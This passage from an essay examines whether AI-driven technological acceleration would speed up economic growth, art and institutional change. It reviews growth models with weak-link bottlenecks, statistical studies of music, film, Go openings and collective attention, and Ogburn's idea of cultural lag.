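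Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, explained this by building the cost disease into a model of automation. Output depends on many tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines, with an elasticity of substitution below one between tasks. Automating another task raises the share of income that goes to the machines' owners. But what machines produce also becomes cheaper, which lowers that share, just as the hospital's spending on diagnosis fell to 1%.

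The two effects can balance. In the paper's example, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so they approach full automation without ever reaching it. The economy then grows at a steady rate, and the owners of capital end up with about a third of all income. Workers still earn the other two thirds, even though their share of the tasks shrinks toward zero. Whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" limits growth.

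Aghion and his coauthors apply the same reasoning to research and find that slow research tasks can also prevent explosive growth. This finding bears on the part of the wide claim about feedback.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale, looked for signs of acceleration in the statistics. He reasoned that information technology can cause an economic singularity only if it substitutes well enough for everything else. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes one of Nordhaus's simulations. Labour is constant, technology improves capital by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Growth accelerates although innovation does not, because capital slowly gains a larger share of the economy.

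*Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six things Nordhaus checked that should already be happening if the real economy were on such a path.

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Prices outside computing were falling slowly |
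| The capital stock grows relative to output | It was shrinking slowly |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | The share was rising by about 0.5% a year, with roughly a century to go |
| Information dominates the capital stock | Its share was rising, with more than a century to go |

Four of the tests fail, and two succeed but at a pace that puts the singularity after 2100. Nordhaus added that AI would have to cover all human activities, including reading bedtime stories to children and selecting presidential candidates.

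The tests are good evidence that computers up to that time had not been replacing people quickly enough to speed up the whole economy, but they are weaker evidence about later machines. Nordhaus's paper had circulated since 2015, so its data come from the era of spreadsheets and databases. One participant in the forum discussion objected that the data cover a short period and that the model makes strong assumptions about how technology changes. An elasticity estimated from machines that do arithmetic may not apply to machines that can do an accountant's whole job. Steady growth in the past also fits the model of Aghion and his coauthors, in which growth does not accelerate even as machines take over nearly everything.

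### Weak links

Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti have done the most detailed recent work on slow activities. They call each task a weak link because the scarcest task limits total output. Their paper *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) sets the elasticity between tasks at 0.3, which is lower than in the top row of the hospital example.

Part of their evidence is the kind that Nordhaus used. In the late 1990s, payments for computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% of American business income. Since 2000 the share has fallen to about 3%, even though computing power has grown enormously. The share would fall like this if the elasticity were below one. This is strong evidence about computers as firms have used them so far, but the data can't reflect much of the recent spending on AI.

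Jones and Tonetti then ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share s of the economy, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With s and σ both at 0.5, this gives the hospital's ceiling of 2. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. Labour receives about two thirds of income, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that pays for cognitive work, which makes a third of the economy. The formula gives these gains:

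| Elasticity | Infinite software | Infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

In the formula, unlimited thinking at no cost raises output by only 19%, just as a town with unlimited architects, lawyers and analysts would still be held back by having the same number of bricklayers, nurses and buses. But the formula leaves the old cognitive workers idle, and in reality many of them would take up the remaining jobs. The result also depends heavily on an elasticity that nobody knows well. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.75 makes the gain more than twelve times as large.

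To project the long run, Jones and Tonetti use a model in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. They run it once assuming that machines keep improving as they have across private business, and once assuming that every industry behaves like the computer industry.

| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
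| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% a year in 2075 | almost 10% a year in 2040 |

In the private-business version, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been with constant growth. In the computer version, income becomes infinite around 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. The difference comes from the strength of the feedback, measured by a number that works much like Moravec's exponent p. Growth explodes when this number exceeds 1, and it is 0.95 in the first version and about 2 in the second. Even at 2, the explosion takes about 40 years because the weak links have to be removed first.

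If some tasks always require people, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, which the authors assume is 0.5% a year. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, infinite productivity in 95% of tasks multiplies output by about 3.6, after which output grows slowly. Their candidates for the last 5% include running a kindergarten classroom, negotiating a delicate business deal, playing professional sports and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Most of these belong to social life or management.

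Jones and Tonetti chose those examples because people seem likely to keep doing these tasks for several decades, but they can't test that choice with the model. They try three assumptions about the last tasks, and in the private-business version the growth paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. If that is right, nobody could tell from growth statistics in 2090 whether machines would ever run a kindergarten.

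Official statistics do not record which tasks machines do, so for the historical estimates the authors asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over in different years. They call this "heroic measurement". If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines in private business may have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6. The estimated gap has also changed between drafts. It is 5 points or more in the abstract of an earlier draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), and 3 in the March draft, though the two define it slightly differently.

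Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, reaches a similar conclusion in less technical terms. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert, and growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of the essay by the managing editor of the journal that published it, adds that organisational and political change can also limit growth. Jones's best historical argument is that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and the arrival of electricity, antibiotics and the internet doesn't seem to have changed that long-run rate.

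### The case for explosive growth

Other economists start from the same equations and expect much more growth. A 2020 review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek covers models in which AI leads to anything from a moderate acceleration to infinite output in finite time. Jones and Tonetti list it, along with 2025 work by the research group Epoch AI, among the studies in which explosive growth is a serious possibility.

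In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI set out the arguments on each side. They define explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30% a year, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth at about even by the end of the century.

Erdil and Besiroglu's main argument is that AI could create a feedback loop between investment and output. Today, investment can add factories but not people. If AI can do people's work, investment can add workers too, and the larger economy can then pay for more workers, machines and research. Research gets harder as people use up the easier ideas, but Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth still explodes if a 1% increase in machines and workers together raises output by at least 0.68%. Most estimates for today's economies are well above that.

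Erdil and Besiroglu also consider a world where machines never do everything. If people keep 10% of tasks, machines are effectively infinitely productive at the rest, and the elasticity is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. The formula from Jones and Tonetti gives only a tenfold rise for the same numbers. Erdil and Besiroglu get a larger rise because they move all the workers and other resources from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, so each of those gets ten times as much.

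| Elasticity | Output if the freed workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

Much therefore depends on whether a former accountant can become a nurse or a violinist. Jones and Tonetti let workers make such moves in their long-run model. If workers can move, a country could have ten times as many string quartets, and so much more live music, even though each performance would take as long as before.

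Researchers disagree about which elasticity to use. Erdil and Besiroglu take a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from estimates for capital and labour in the United States. Jones and Tonetti reply, in effect, that such estimates are upper bounds, because when machines get cheaper, firms also move tasks from people to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. That seems a good reason to prefer a lower number, though a 27-fold gain is still very large.

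How quickly such a gain arrives matters as much as its size. A hundredfold rise means growth of more than 30% a year if it takes less than about 18 years, but under 10% a year if it takes 50. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that long delays are possible, but argue that most of the growth would come at the end, because the last tasks hold back all the others.

In their formula, with an elasticity of 0.5, output is proportional to 1/f², where f is the share of tasks not yet automated. If machines take over 1% of the original tasks every year, half the tasks are left after 50 years and output has quadrupled, an average growth rate of less than 3% a year. Between years 90 and 95, the share left falls from 10% to 5% and output quadruples again, growing by about 32% a year. If machines instead take over 1% of the *remaining* tasks every year, as in the example from Aghion and his coauthors, output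 grows by about 2% a year forever.

So an optimist and a sceptic can agree about the elasticity and the first half of automation but still disagree completely about growth, because they differ on whether the last tasks will be automated as fast as the earlier ones. If those last tasks are ones such as care, negotiation and teaching, explosive growth in these models depends on part of the wide claim, since machines would have to take over social and managerial work as well as technical work. If only the narrow claim holds, computing could keep improving very rapidly while total output grew much as before.

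Erdil and Besiroglu review the main objections and judge most of them unlikely to block explosive growth on their own. They point out that physical limits are some way off, because only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up. They also warn against treating the objections as independent, since several depend on the same elasticity.

Their answer on regulation is less convincing for the institutions in this dispute. They accept that laws could create an artificial bottleneck by requiring human supervision in courtrooms and hospitals. But they think such rules would have to hold almost everywhere for decades, against huge incentives to break them. Their precedent is England's attempt to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country. Smugglers got both out between the 1780s and the 1840s, and the government gave up. This shows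 how hard it is to keep a technology from rivals, but it is weak evidence about rules inside a country, because smuggling in a technology doesn't make a machine's court judgment legally valid.

The replies to Jones and Tonetti mostly concern speed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a personal blog post, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to the importance economists give to weak links. Even economists who expect modest effects differ widely. Jones and Tonetti cite one estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and another of 0.7 points that rests on different empirical choices.

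### Jobs that people want people to do

Full automation removes the limit on growth only if customers accept the result. If opera audiences insist on live singers, for example, no improvement in synthetic voices will remove the limit.

Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that many who raise this objection have not taken seriously the idea of an AI that can do whatever people do. They are partly right. Few buyers of a shirt care who sewed it, and a patient who distrusts a machine today may change their mind when it makes fewer mistakes than the doctor. The reply works less well where the person is part of what the customer is buying, as when spectators watch a sprinter even though they know a motorcycle is faster.

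How much such a preference would slow growth again depends on the elasticity. Suppose that 5% of spending goes to things people want other people to do, as in Hanson's variant, and that the quantity of these things stays fixed while machines produce 100 times as much of everything else.

| Elasticity | Output | Human-made share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 times | 84% |
| 1 | 79 times | 5% |
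| 2 | 91 times | 0.5% |

Hanson's 5% stays at 5% only in the middle row. At an elasticity of 0.5, people who already have all the machine-made goods they want spend most of their income on concerts, carers and sport, and output can never exceed 20 times its starting level. At an elasticity of 2, a preference for human work hardly affects total output. Experiments can test whether people have this preference, but its effect on growth also depends on what they would buy if machine-made goods were nearly free, which is much harder to test.

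Such a bottleneck would limit total output, but it would slow technological progress only if research depended on the human-made service. Technology could therefore advance explosively while measured output grew modestly and concerts took as long to perform as ever.

### Art in the output statistics

These models treat a work of art as a quantity of something people buy, which limits what we can learn from them about art. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks that people have always done in some form. New inventions enter the model as new ways of doing old tasks, as when a farmer replaces an ox and plough with a satellite-guided tractor. Cinema would have to count as a better way of telling stories, so the model could show stories becoming cheaper but not the invention of an art form. They tried adding new kinds of goods, but this made the model much more complicated, and they left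 it for later work.

Official output figures also miss things that people enjoy without paying. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have raised American growth by only about 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged about 2.5%. That is reassuring for measuring the economy, but the estimate reflects the content's monetary value rather than its quality. If the quartets composed next year were the best in a century, but concert halls sold the same number of tickets at the same prices, measured output would not change.

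## The historical record of art and science: has creative work sped up?

If a technological singularity would extend to art, two centuries of accelerating technology should have had a visible effect on the arts. A composer in 1800 wrote with a quill and heard other people's music only when somebody nearby played it, while one in 2000 had recordings of almost everything and software that could play back a draft. The historical record can show whether better tools and many more artists were enough to speed up art, though not what happens once machines do the composing.

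In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued that the arts and sciences had been accelerating for a very long time and would soon stop. He thought the arts had sped up so much that they were nearly finished. Vinge later drew on the book for his picture of a golden age without progress.

### Styles that run out

Caltech professor Delbrück wrote in a review of Stent's book that Stent expected the arts to end because styles were changing ever faster while works meant less and less.

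Stent's mechanism begins with a canon, the rules that govern how artists in a tradition handle their material. Owen Paepke, in *Response to John Gordon's "Saving the Visual Arts"*, explains it with music. If Bach wrote perfect fugues, any fugue by Mozart would seem either worse than Bach's or derivative of them, so Mozart had to relax the rules to do something worthy of his talent. His best successors faced the same choice under looser rules, and generations later John Cage had hardly any rules left to relax. Nobody can surprise an audience by breaking a rule that others broke long ago, so the process runs in one direction. By the end, Stent wrote, the artist's freedom "creates very great difficulties for the appreciation of his work".

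This explains why styles loosen, but it explains less well why they loosen ever faster. One possible reason is that the nineteenth century had more composers, and they heard about each other's work sooner, so they would have run out of rules to break more quickly. On this reading, technology sped up art and so brought its end closer.

Some statistical evidence supports the loosening. *Statistical Evolutionary Laws in Music Styles* reports that rare musical events became steadily more frequent in Western classical music, and that the spread in their frequency grew at about the same rate as the average. In the paper's model, where creators and their judges influence each other and value both novelty and typicality, the use of rare events grows almost exponentially. This growth is unusually regular for an art, but it has a limit, because no kind of event can make up more than 100% of a piece.

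Dickerson found Stent's chapter on the arts "totally unconvincing". Stent had equated modern music with Schoenberg and Cage and ignored jazz and rock, which were thriving at the time. Rules may run out in one tradition while musicians elsewhere start on a new set. Dickerson compared Stent to an early farmer who measures progress by the number of newly domesticated species. After the first goats, beans and ducks, that farmer would conclude that progress had stopped, even though people had yet to develop writing or build cities.

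*Bicycles, Baseball, Bacteria & Bach* (Shermer, 1996) reviews *Full House*, in which the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould uses baseball to make a similar argument. No batter has averaged .400 over a season since 1941. Gould's explanation was that batters, pitchers and fielders had all improved and were crowding towards a "right wall", the limit of what a human body can do, so the best batters stood out less.

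Gould's last example was music. Far more people could now learn to compose than in the seventeenth century, yet he saw no new Bach or Beethoven. He suggested that perhaps "the range of accessible styles can become exhausted", because human brains can follow only so much. Audiences also expect a great composer to invent a style, so someone who wrote superbly in Mozart's style would get little credit.

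Shermer accepted Gould's argument for baseball but doubted that it applied to Bach, since "there is no .400 equivalent in the arts". Batting averages are precise enough to show that George Brett, who hit .390 in 1980, was five hits short of .400. Nobody can say how far a symphony falls short of the limit, or whether there is one. If Gould was right, a machine that composed a thousand times faster would only reach the limit sooner, because the limit lies in the listeners.

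### Counts of acclaimed work

In *Where's Today's Beethoven?*, Holden Karnofsky examined Gould's puzzle quantitatively. He counted the artists, scientists and works that critics rank highest and sorted them by date. His counts measure critical acclaim, which he distinguishes from quality, and have a strong Western bias.

Karnofsky's longest data series on people comes from *Human Accomplishment*, a book that ranks about 4,000 figures by how much space reference works give them. The book's coverage ends in 1950, so he added more recent lists and gives their sources in his *Supplement for "Where's today's Beethoven?"*.

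| Field | Source | Acclaimed output per year |
|---|---|---|
| Art, literature and music, 1400–1950 | Space in reference works | Rose |
| Science, 1400–1950 | Space in reference works | Rose |
| Films | A critics' list of 1,000 | Fell from before 1970 |
| Albums | A critics' list of 1,000 | Fell steeply after 1980 |
| Television series and video games | Lists of about 100 each | Rose as films and albums fell |

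Adjusting for population changes the results only a little. There were perhaps 50% more acclaimed artists per person between 1450 and 1650 than in the following centuries, while the number of acclaimed scientists per person rose over time.

The decline appears when Karnofsky divides by the "effective population", his term for people with enough education, health and security to have a realistic chance of doing great work. He built an index of it from literacy, urbanisation, extreme poverty and university degrees. For the years after 1930 he started from the number of researchers, which grew by 2.5% to 5% a year, but he capped this part of the index at 2% a year because he didn't trust the steeper figures. He then multiplied the index by population. If the population grows by 1% a year, the number of potential creators doubles in about 23 years, so if the flow of acclaimed work stays constant,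 the amount per potential creator halves in that time.

By this measure, both art and science decline fairly steadily after a field's first peak. Karnofsky wrote that he didn't "particularly stand behind" his adjusted charts for films, albums, television and games.

The fixed length of the lists is another reason for caution. A list of the best 1,000 films can't grow, however good films become. If the number of potential film-makers grows by 3% a year, acclaimed films per film-maker can hold steady only if about half the list comes from the last 23 years, so critics would have to drop old favourites quickly. Such a list is therefore almost bound to show a decline per person, and it can't show whether the thousandth-best film today is better than the thousandth-best of 1960.

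The raw totals are more informative about acceleration. Between 1400 and 1950, the rate at which acclaimed art was produced rose about as fast as the population, even though printing, railways and recorded sound arrived during that period. Population growth seems to account for nearly all of the increase.

### Innovation as mining

Karnofsky's preferred explanation is the "innovation as mining" hypothesis, which holds that new ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. A new field starts with many good ideas that are easy to find, but as more people join it, each finds less.

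The standard economic study of this question in science and technology is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Productivity growth in the United States has been roughly constant since the 1930s, while the number of researchers has risen sharply. At the growth rates Karnofsky took from the study, there are between 7 and 50 times as many researchers after 80 years. If productivity still grows at the same rate, each researcher contributes between a seventh and a fiftieth as much to that growth as before.

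It is less obvious why art should work like this, since Beethoven's Fifth Symphony did not use up a law of nature that others could have discovered. Karnofsky, in *How artistic ideas could get harder to find*, answers that people enjoy a work partly by comparing it with others they know. A film that copied *Star Wars* and improved it slightly would please them less than seeing the original again. Each great work that an audience knows therefore removes an option for later artists. Software does not have this problem. New versions of a program are usually better than the old ones, while film sequels are usually worse than the first film despite bigger budgets.

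Old works also give artists material, as *Romeo and Juliet* did for *West Side Story*. Karnofsky thinks whether this makes up for the ideas they use up depends on the audience. Devoted fans follow references and reward radical departures, while much of the mass market doesn't know or mind that an idea is old. Ideas run out fastest for artists who want to be both original and widely loved, as Beethoven and Shakespeare were.

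If creative work is like mining, each new idea takes more effort to find than the one before. If, for example, each takes 1% more and total effort grows by 3% a year, the flow settles at about three ideas a year, because difficulty then rises as fast as effort. If machines in a singularity multiplied effort by ten once, and it then grew at the old rate, people would get about 230 extra ideas, most of them early on, and the flow would fall back to three a year. If machines instead made effort grow by 30% a year, the flow would rise to about 26 ideas a year and stay there.

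The mining hypothesis is therefore compatible with the wide claim only if the creative workforce keeps growing much faster than it used to. In *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, Karnofsky expects stagnation by default and names population growth, wider access to education and artificial intelligence as the most likely ways to avoid it. He adds that advanced AI "could cause an explosion in innovation".

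### Golden ages and bad taste

Two other explanations compete with mining. According to the "golden age" hypothesis, some past societies were better at producing great work. The most striking candidate is ancient Greece, with almost 23 acclaimed figures per million people born in the second half of the fifth century BC. The highest rate in any European country after 1400 is 5.4, in the Netherlands between 1600 and 1649. If Greek institutions were responsible, creative progress depends much more on patrons, schools and public taste than on tools.

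Karnofsky thinks the Greeks achieved so much mostly because they came early. Of the 72 figures in the data from before 400 BC, 66 were Greek, so nearly everything was still there for them to find. He also notes that productivity fell smoothly in most fields, whereas cultural changes should have made it fluctuate. This is reasonable, but his effective population grows smoothly, which would produce a smooth decline by itself.

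According to the "bad taste" hypothesis, critics are biased towards old work. Karnofsky tested this informally by charting lists of the greatest baseball and basketball players. These lists also favour the past, although he has little doubt that the level of play has improved in both sports. The result also fits Gould's explanation, because a champion who stands out among weak opponents is easier to remember than one of thirty excellent players.

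Readers persuaded Karnofsky to go further, and in *Reader reactions and update on "Where's Today's Beethoven"* he conceded that he had given too little weight to bad taste. Part of the evidence was *Rolling Stone* magazine's ranking of the 500 best songs, compiled in 2004 and again in 2021. Both times the voters put the peak a few decades back, but it moved forward by about seven years between the rankings. It should not have moved if the songs of some particular year really were the best ever, and it should have moved by about 17 years if voters only preferred the music of their youth, so the seven-year shift suggests some of each. In *Sight and Sound* magazine's polls of film critics, by contrast, the average date of the ten best films stayed around 1945.

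Other readers suspected crowding, as in the imaginary country whose critics could read only one novel in 200. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably important, but replied that if there are a hundred times as many musicians, the best should be better than ever and should rise to the top of the rankings, which they don't. His reply assumes that critics find the best musicians.

The concession matters a good deal for the arts but hardly at all for technology, where productivity figures don't depend on anyone's taste. Karnofsky wrote that someone who could forget reputations might find no stagnation in art to explain. In that case, his counts record critics' habits and can't show whether art slowed down or sped up.

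### Songs, cars and finches

Some researchers measure the works themselves instead of relying on critics. In a 2020 study, Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues treated songs or cars like a population of animals and tracked how its traits changed. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they used 17,094 songs from the American Billboard Hot 100 between 1960 and 2010, 2,210 car models from 1950 to 2010, 2,203 novels from 1840 to 1890, and 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal* from 1960 to 2008. The traits included loud guitars, wheelbase and engine power, and topics such as "grief and sorrow".

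Biologists often measure the speed of evolution in haldanes, the number of standard deviations by which a trait's average changes in one generation. If car wheelbases average 270 cm with a standard deviation of 20 cm, a rise in the average to 274 cm over ten years is a change of a fifth of a standard deviation. If a generation is one year, that is 0.02 haldanes.

Lambert and his colleagues compared the songs, cars and texts in their study with Darwin's finches, moths and other animals that biologists had chosen because they might evolve visibly within decades. The cultural traits changed about as fast as the traits of many of these animals. "The songs change but the music kind of stays the same," Leroi said. Guitar rock, for example, goes out of fashion, then comes back a few years later when it sounds fresh again. Cosmos' *Modern culture actually isn't evolving that quickly* quotes the team's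 conclusion that "some constraining force" holds much of culture in place. Leroi thinks that force is people's love of the familiar.

This supports the narrow claim more than the wide one. In *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (Inside Science, 2020), Leroi said that computers, which were missing from the data, would almost certainly have turned out to evolve very fast. So computing advanced rapidly over the same fifty years in which hit songs changed slowly.

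The method can miss improvements, as the medical articles show. Their topics were much the same in 2008 as in 1960, although treatments had changed enormously. An article on heart disease is classified by its topic, regardless of whether patients survive. Art could likewise improve without any change in the traits measured.

The anthropologist Charles Perreault objected to the comparison. He argued that because moths and snails reproduce about once a year, it would be fairer to consider how fast they would evolve if they lived as long as people. Leroi replied that a song's offspring are the songs it inspires, which take roughly a year to appear.

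Perreault's own work is more relevant to acceleration. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) compared changes in human technologies with changes in animals' bodies and found that culture changed faster, even after allowing for generation times. He also found that change appears faster when it is measured over shorter intervals. For example, if hemlines moved up or down by 5 cm at random each year, after a hundred years they would typically be only about 50 cm from where they began, because most of the moves would cancel out. The measured rate of change would be 5 cm a year over one year, but about half a centimetre a year over a century.

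People usually know recent history in more detail than distant history, so recent culture would seem to change faster even if the pace had never altered. This is a serious problem for Stent's claim that artistic styles have changed faster and faster, and for any timeline of art movements that gets more crowded towards the present.

### Revolutions in pop

An average over fifty years can also hide bursts of change. *The Evolution of Popular Music* (2015), by Mauch and colleagues, looked for such bursts in the Hot 100 between 1960 and 2010. The researchers divided the period into 200 quarters and calculated how much each quarter's music differed from every other's in harmony and in timbre, the character of the sound. They reported three revolutions, around 1964, 1983 and 1991, and the last was the largest. From each peak to the next trough, the pace of change fell by a factor of four to six.

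*You say you found a revolution*, by Underwood, Long and colleagues, accepted the data but rejected the significance test. The method compares differences across a date with differences within the periods on either side of it, and counts the date as a revolution if the first are much larger. But differences across the date will always be larger, so the method finds a break even when change is perfectly steady. If music changes by exactly one unit a year for four years, the two years before the midpoint differ by 1, as do the two after it, but the pairs that straddle the midpoint differ by 2 on average.

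Mauch and colleagues had judged significance by scrambling the order of the quarters, which destroys this pattern. Almost any real history looks revolutionary next to a scrambled one, and every point in their timeline had come out as significant. Underwood and his coauthors instead shuffled differences only among pairs of quarters the same distance apart. This preserves music's drift over time but spreads it randomly.

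The corrected test confirms the changes around 1983 and 1991 but not the one around 1964, the year of the British Invasion. It also shows a marked slowdown after 1995 that the original test did not. Pop changed at 171% of its average pace between 1990 and 1994, but at only 29% between 2001 and 2005.

Home recording, file sharing and online music shops all spread in those years, while the sound of the charts changed more slowly than at any other time since 1960. This suggests that better technology does not automatically make musical style change faster. But the charts cover only the most popular songs. Underwood and his coauthors point out that cultural change might also mean that the market divides ever more finely. If listeners split into a hundred niches, the music in each could change quickly while the national average barely moves.

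### Faster attention, slower styles

Many people nevertheless feel that culture is speeding up, and in one respect they are right, because topics have been rising and falling faster. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) found that a hashtag stayed among the 50 most used on Twitter for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016.

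The team found steeper rises and falls in the use of phrases from a century of books, in four decades of cinema ticket sales, and in Google searches and Reddit comments. Topics peaked at about the same level of popularity as before, but they reached that peak and faded sooner.

Their explanation is a model in which topics compete for a fixed supply of attention. People imitate what is popular at a rate r_p, and get bored of what they have already consumed at a rate r_c. For one topic without rivals, and a public that never forgets, attention at a time s after the peak is

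L = (2K/r_c) × r_p e^(−r_p s) / (1 + e^(−r_p s))²

where K sets how much attention is available. At the peak this is K r_p/(2r_c), which depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Doubling both rates therefore leaves the peak as high as before, but the topic passes in half the time. The total attention it receives is 2K/r_c, so that halves too.

This is solid evidence that communication technology has sped up one part of social life, but not that creative progress has become faster. A film that fills cinemas for three weeks instead of eight has not been made any faster, and its director may have less time to influence anyone. Citations of scientific papers and visits to Wikipedia pages were exceptions to the trend and showed almost no acceleration, perhaps because people use them to find things out and care less about what is new.

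By 2025 critics were complaining that culture had slowed down. ArtsJournal describes a growing number of them asking whether twenty-first-century culture has reached a dead end. W. David Marx's book *Blank Space* argues that people will remember 2000 to 2025 as a creative dark age.

The slowdown in pop after 1995 supports Marx, though those data stop in 2010. But critics in both 2004 and 2021 placed the peak of popular music a few decades earlier, so we would expect a complaint in 2025 that the recent past was barren whether or not it was. The impressions of rapid change and stagnation can also both be true, because attention turns over quickly. People who follow cultural news see something new every twelve hours, even though the songs sound much the same as they did ten years ago.

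### What superhuman players did to Go

None of these records includes a machine that does the creative part better than people, but the record of the board game Go does. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and programs that anyone can use have since surpassed all human players. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied the openings of 118,348 games played between people from 1600 to 2024.

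Opening styles in Go rise and fall much as styles do in music. New ones multiplied in the early twentieth century, as newspapers printed games and a professional institute formed in Japan, and many died out during the Cold War. The pace picked up again with the internet and AlphaGo, but AI disrupted the choice of openings only modestly and briefly. Beheim interprets this as people and machines converging in small steps rather than through a revolution.

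Go is not an art, and copying a strong move helps a player in a way that copying a strong tune does not help a composer. Openings are also only a small part of the game, and Beheim reduced them to the first two moves. He cites other research finding that human players became more skilled and more willing to try new moves after AlphaGo. Still, machines produce new ideas in Go, which believers in a wide singularity say did not happen earlier in history. Over eight years, this produced better players and a short burst of stylistic change.

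### More ideas to combine

The economist Martin Weitzman proposed almost the opposite of the mining hypothesis, which treats ideas as a stock that people use up, in his 1998 paper "Recombinant Growth". New ideas often come from combining old ones, so a larger stock makes more combinations possible. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950, and a thousand make almost half a million. The number of possible combinations eventually outgrows any exponential curve.

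Popular music often combines existing styles, as the hit "Old Town Road" did with country and rap. If recombination were all that mattered, art should have sped up long ago, because each generation of artists has had more to combine.

Weitzman's own answer was that the limit becomes the capacity to work out which combinations are any good, which grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. A record label that can develop 200 acts a year will develop 200 whether there are five thousand possible combinations or half a million. Machines could raise this limit steeply where they can judge the results, as they can with a proof. In music, they can produce the combinations, but listeners still have to decide which ones they like.

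Larger populations don't automatically combine more ideas. Beheim found that the variety of Go openings rose with the number of players up to a point and then fell. The recent fall came as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones, so a style that would once have survived in one city now has to compete with the most popular style worldwide.

The law restricts recombination in art more than in science. A physicist can build on a colleague's result the day it appears, but a novelist who wants to use another writer's characters may have to wait until long after that writer's death. Karnofsky thinks shorter copyright terms would lead to more work that is accessible and original. If he is right, a legislature could speed up some kinds of art without any new technology, and could also limit what fast machines are allowed to combine.

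### New art forms

Technology's most direct effect on art may be to create new forms, which most of these records leave out. A chart of hit songs, for example, doesn't include video games. Karnofsky found that a study of the most important artworks of the twentieth century listed only eight, six of them from between 1907 and 1919. The shortage of later works need not mean that art collapsed, because people who might once have painted had gone into film, television and games.

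Technology can also reopen an old field. In Karnofsky's counts, the number of acclaimed films peaks twice, and the second peak coincides fairly well with the spread of colour. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who had commented on Vinge's essay in 1998, told Karnofsky that new fields can start their own golden ages, as computer science did after Alan Turing's work. Karnofsky replied that new fields are getting scarcer too. By his rough count, six major sciences took their modern form by the seventeenth century, and only three or four have appeared since 1800, although far more people have been looking.

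Nobody seems to have made a similar count for the arts, and a fair one would be hard to make. Photography, cinema and video games are obvious entries, but a historian would have to decide whether the podcast is a new form or a kind of radio. Recent forms have also had less time to build a reputation, and one that began in 2020 might need decades. Karnofsky attributed a drop in acclaimed books at the end of his series to the same cause, since new books take years to get onto lists of great ones.

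## The historical record of firms and institutions: how long new technology takes to change them

New technologies have also taken decades to change firms and laws. The evidence is better than it is for art, because historians can often date both the invention and the reform that followed it.

### Ogburn's cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn named this delay cultural lag in *Social Change* (1922). He distinguished material culture, such as machines and buildings, from the customs and laws people use to adapt to it, which he called adaptive culture. He argued that material culture usually changes first, so people live for a time under rules made for conditions that no longer exist.

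Ogburn's most detailed example was compensation for injuries at work. Under American common law, an injured worker had to sue the employer and prove negligence. This worked tolerably well while tools were simple and accidents rare. But from about 1840 employers could argue in their defense that the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job, had been careless too, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake. By 1870 about 3.5 million American men worked in industry, transport and trade. Using the accident rate of 1913, Ogburn estimated that 3,500 of them died at work in 1870. State laws giving injured workers almost automatic compensation did not take hold until after 1910.

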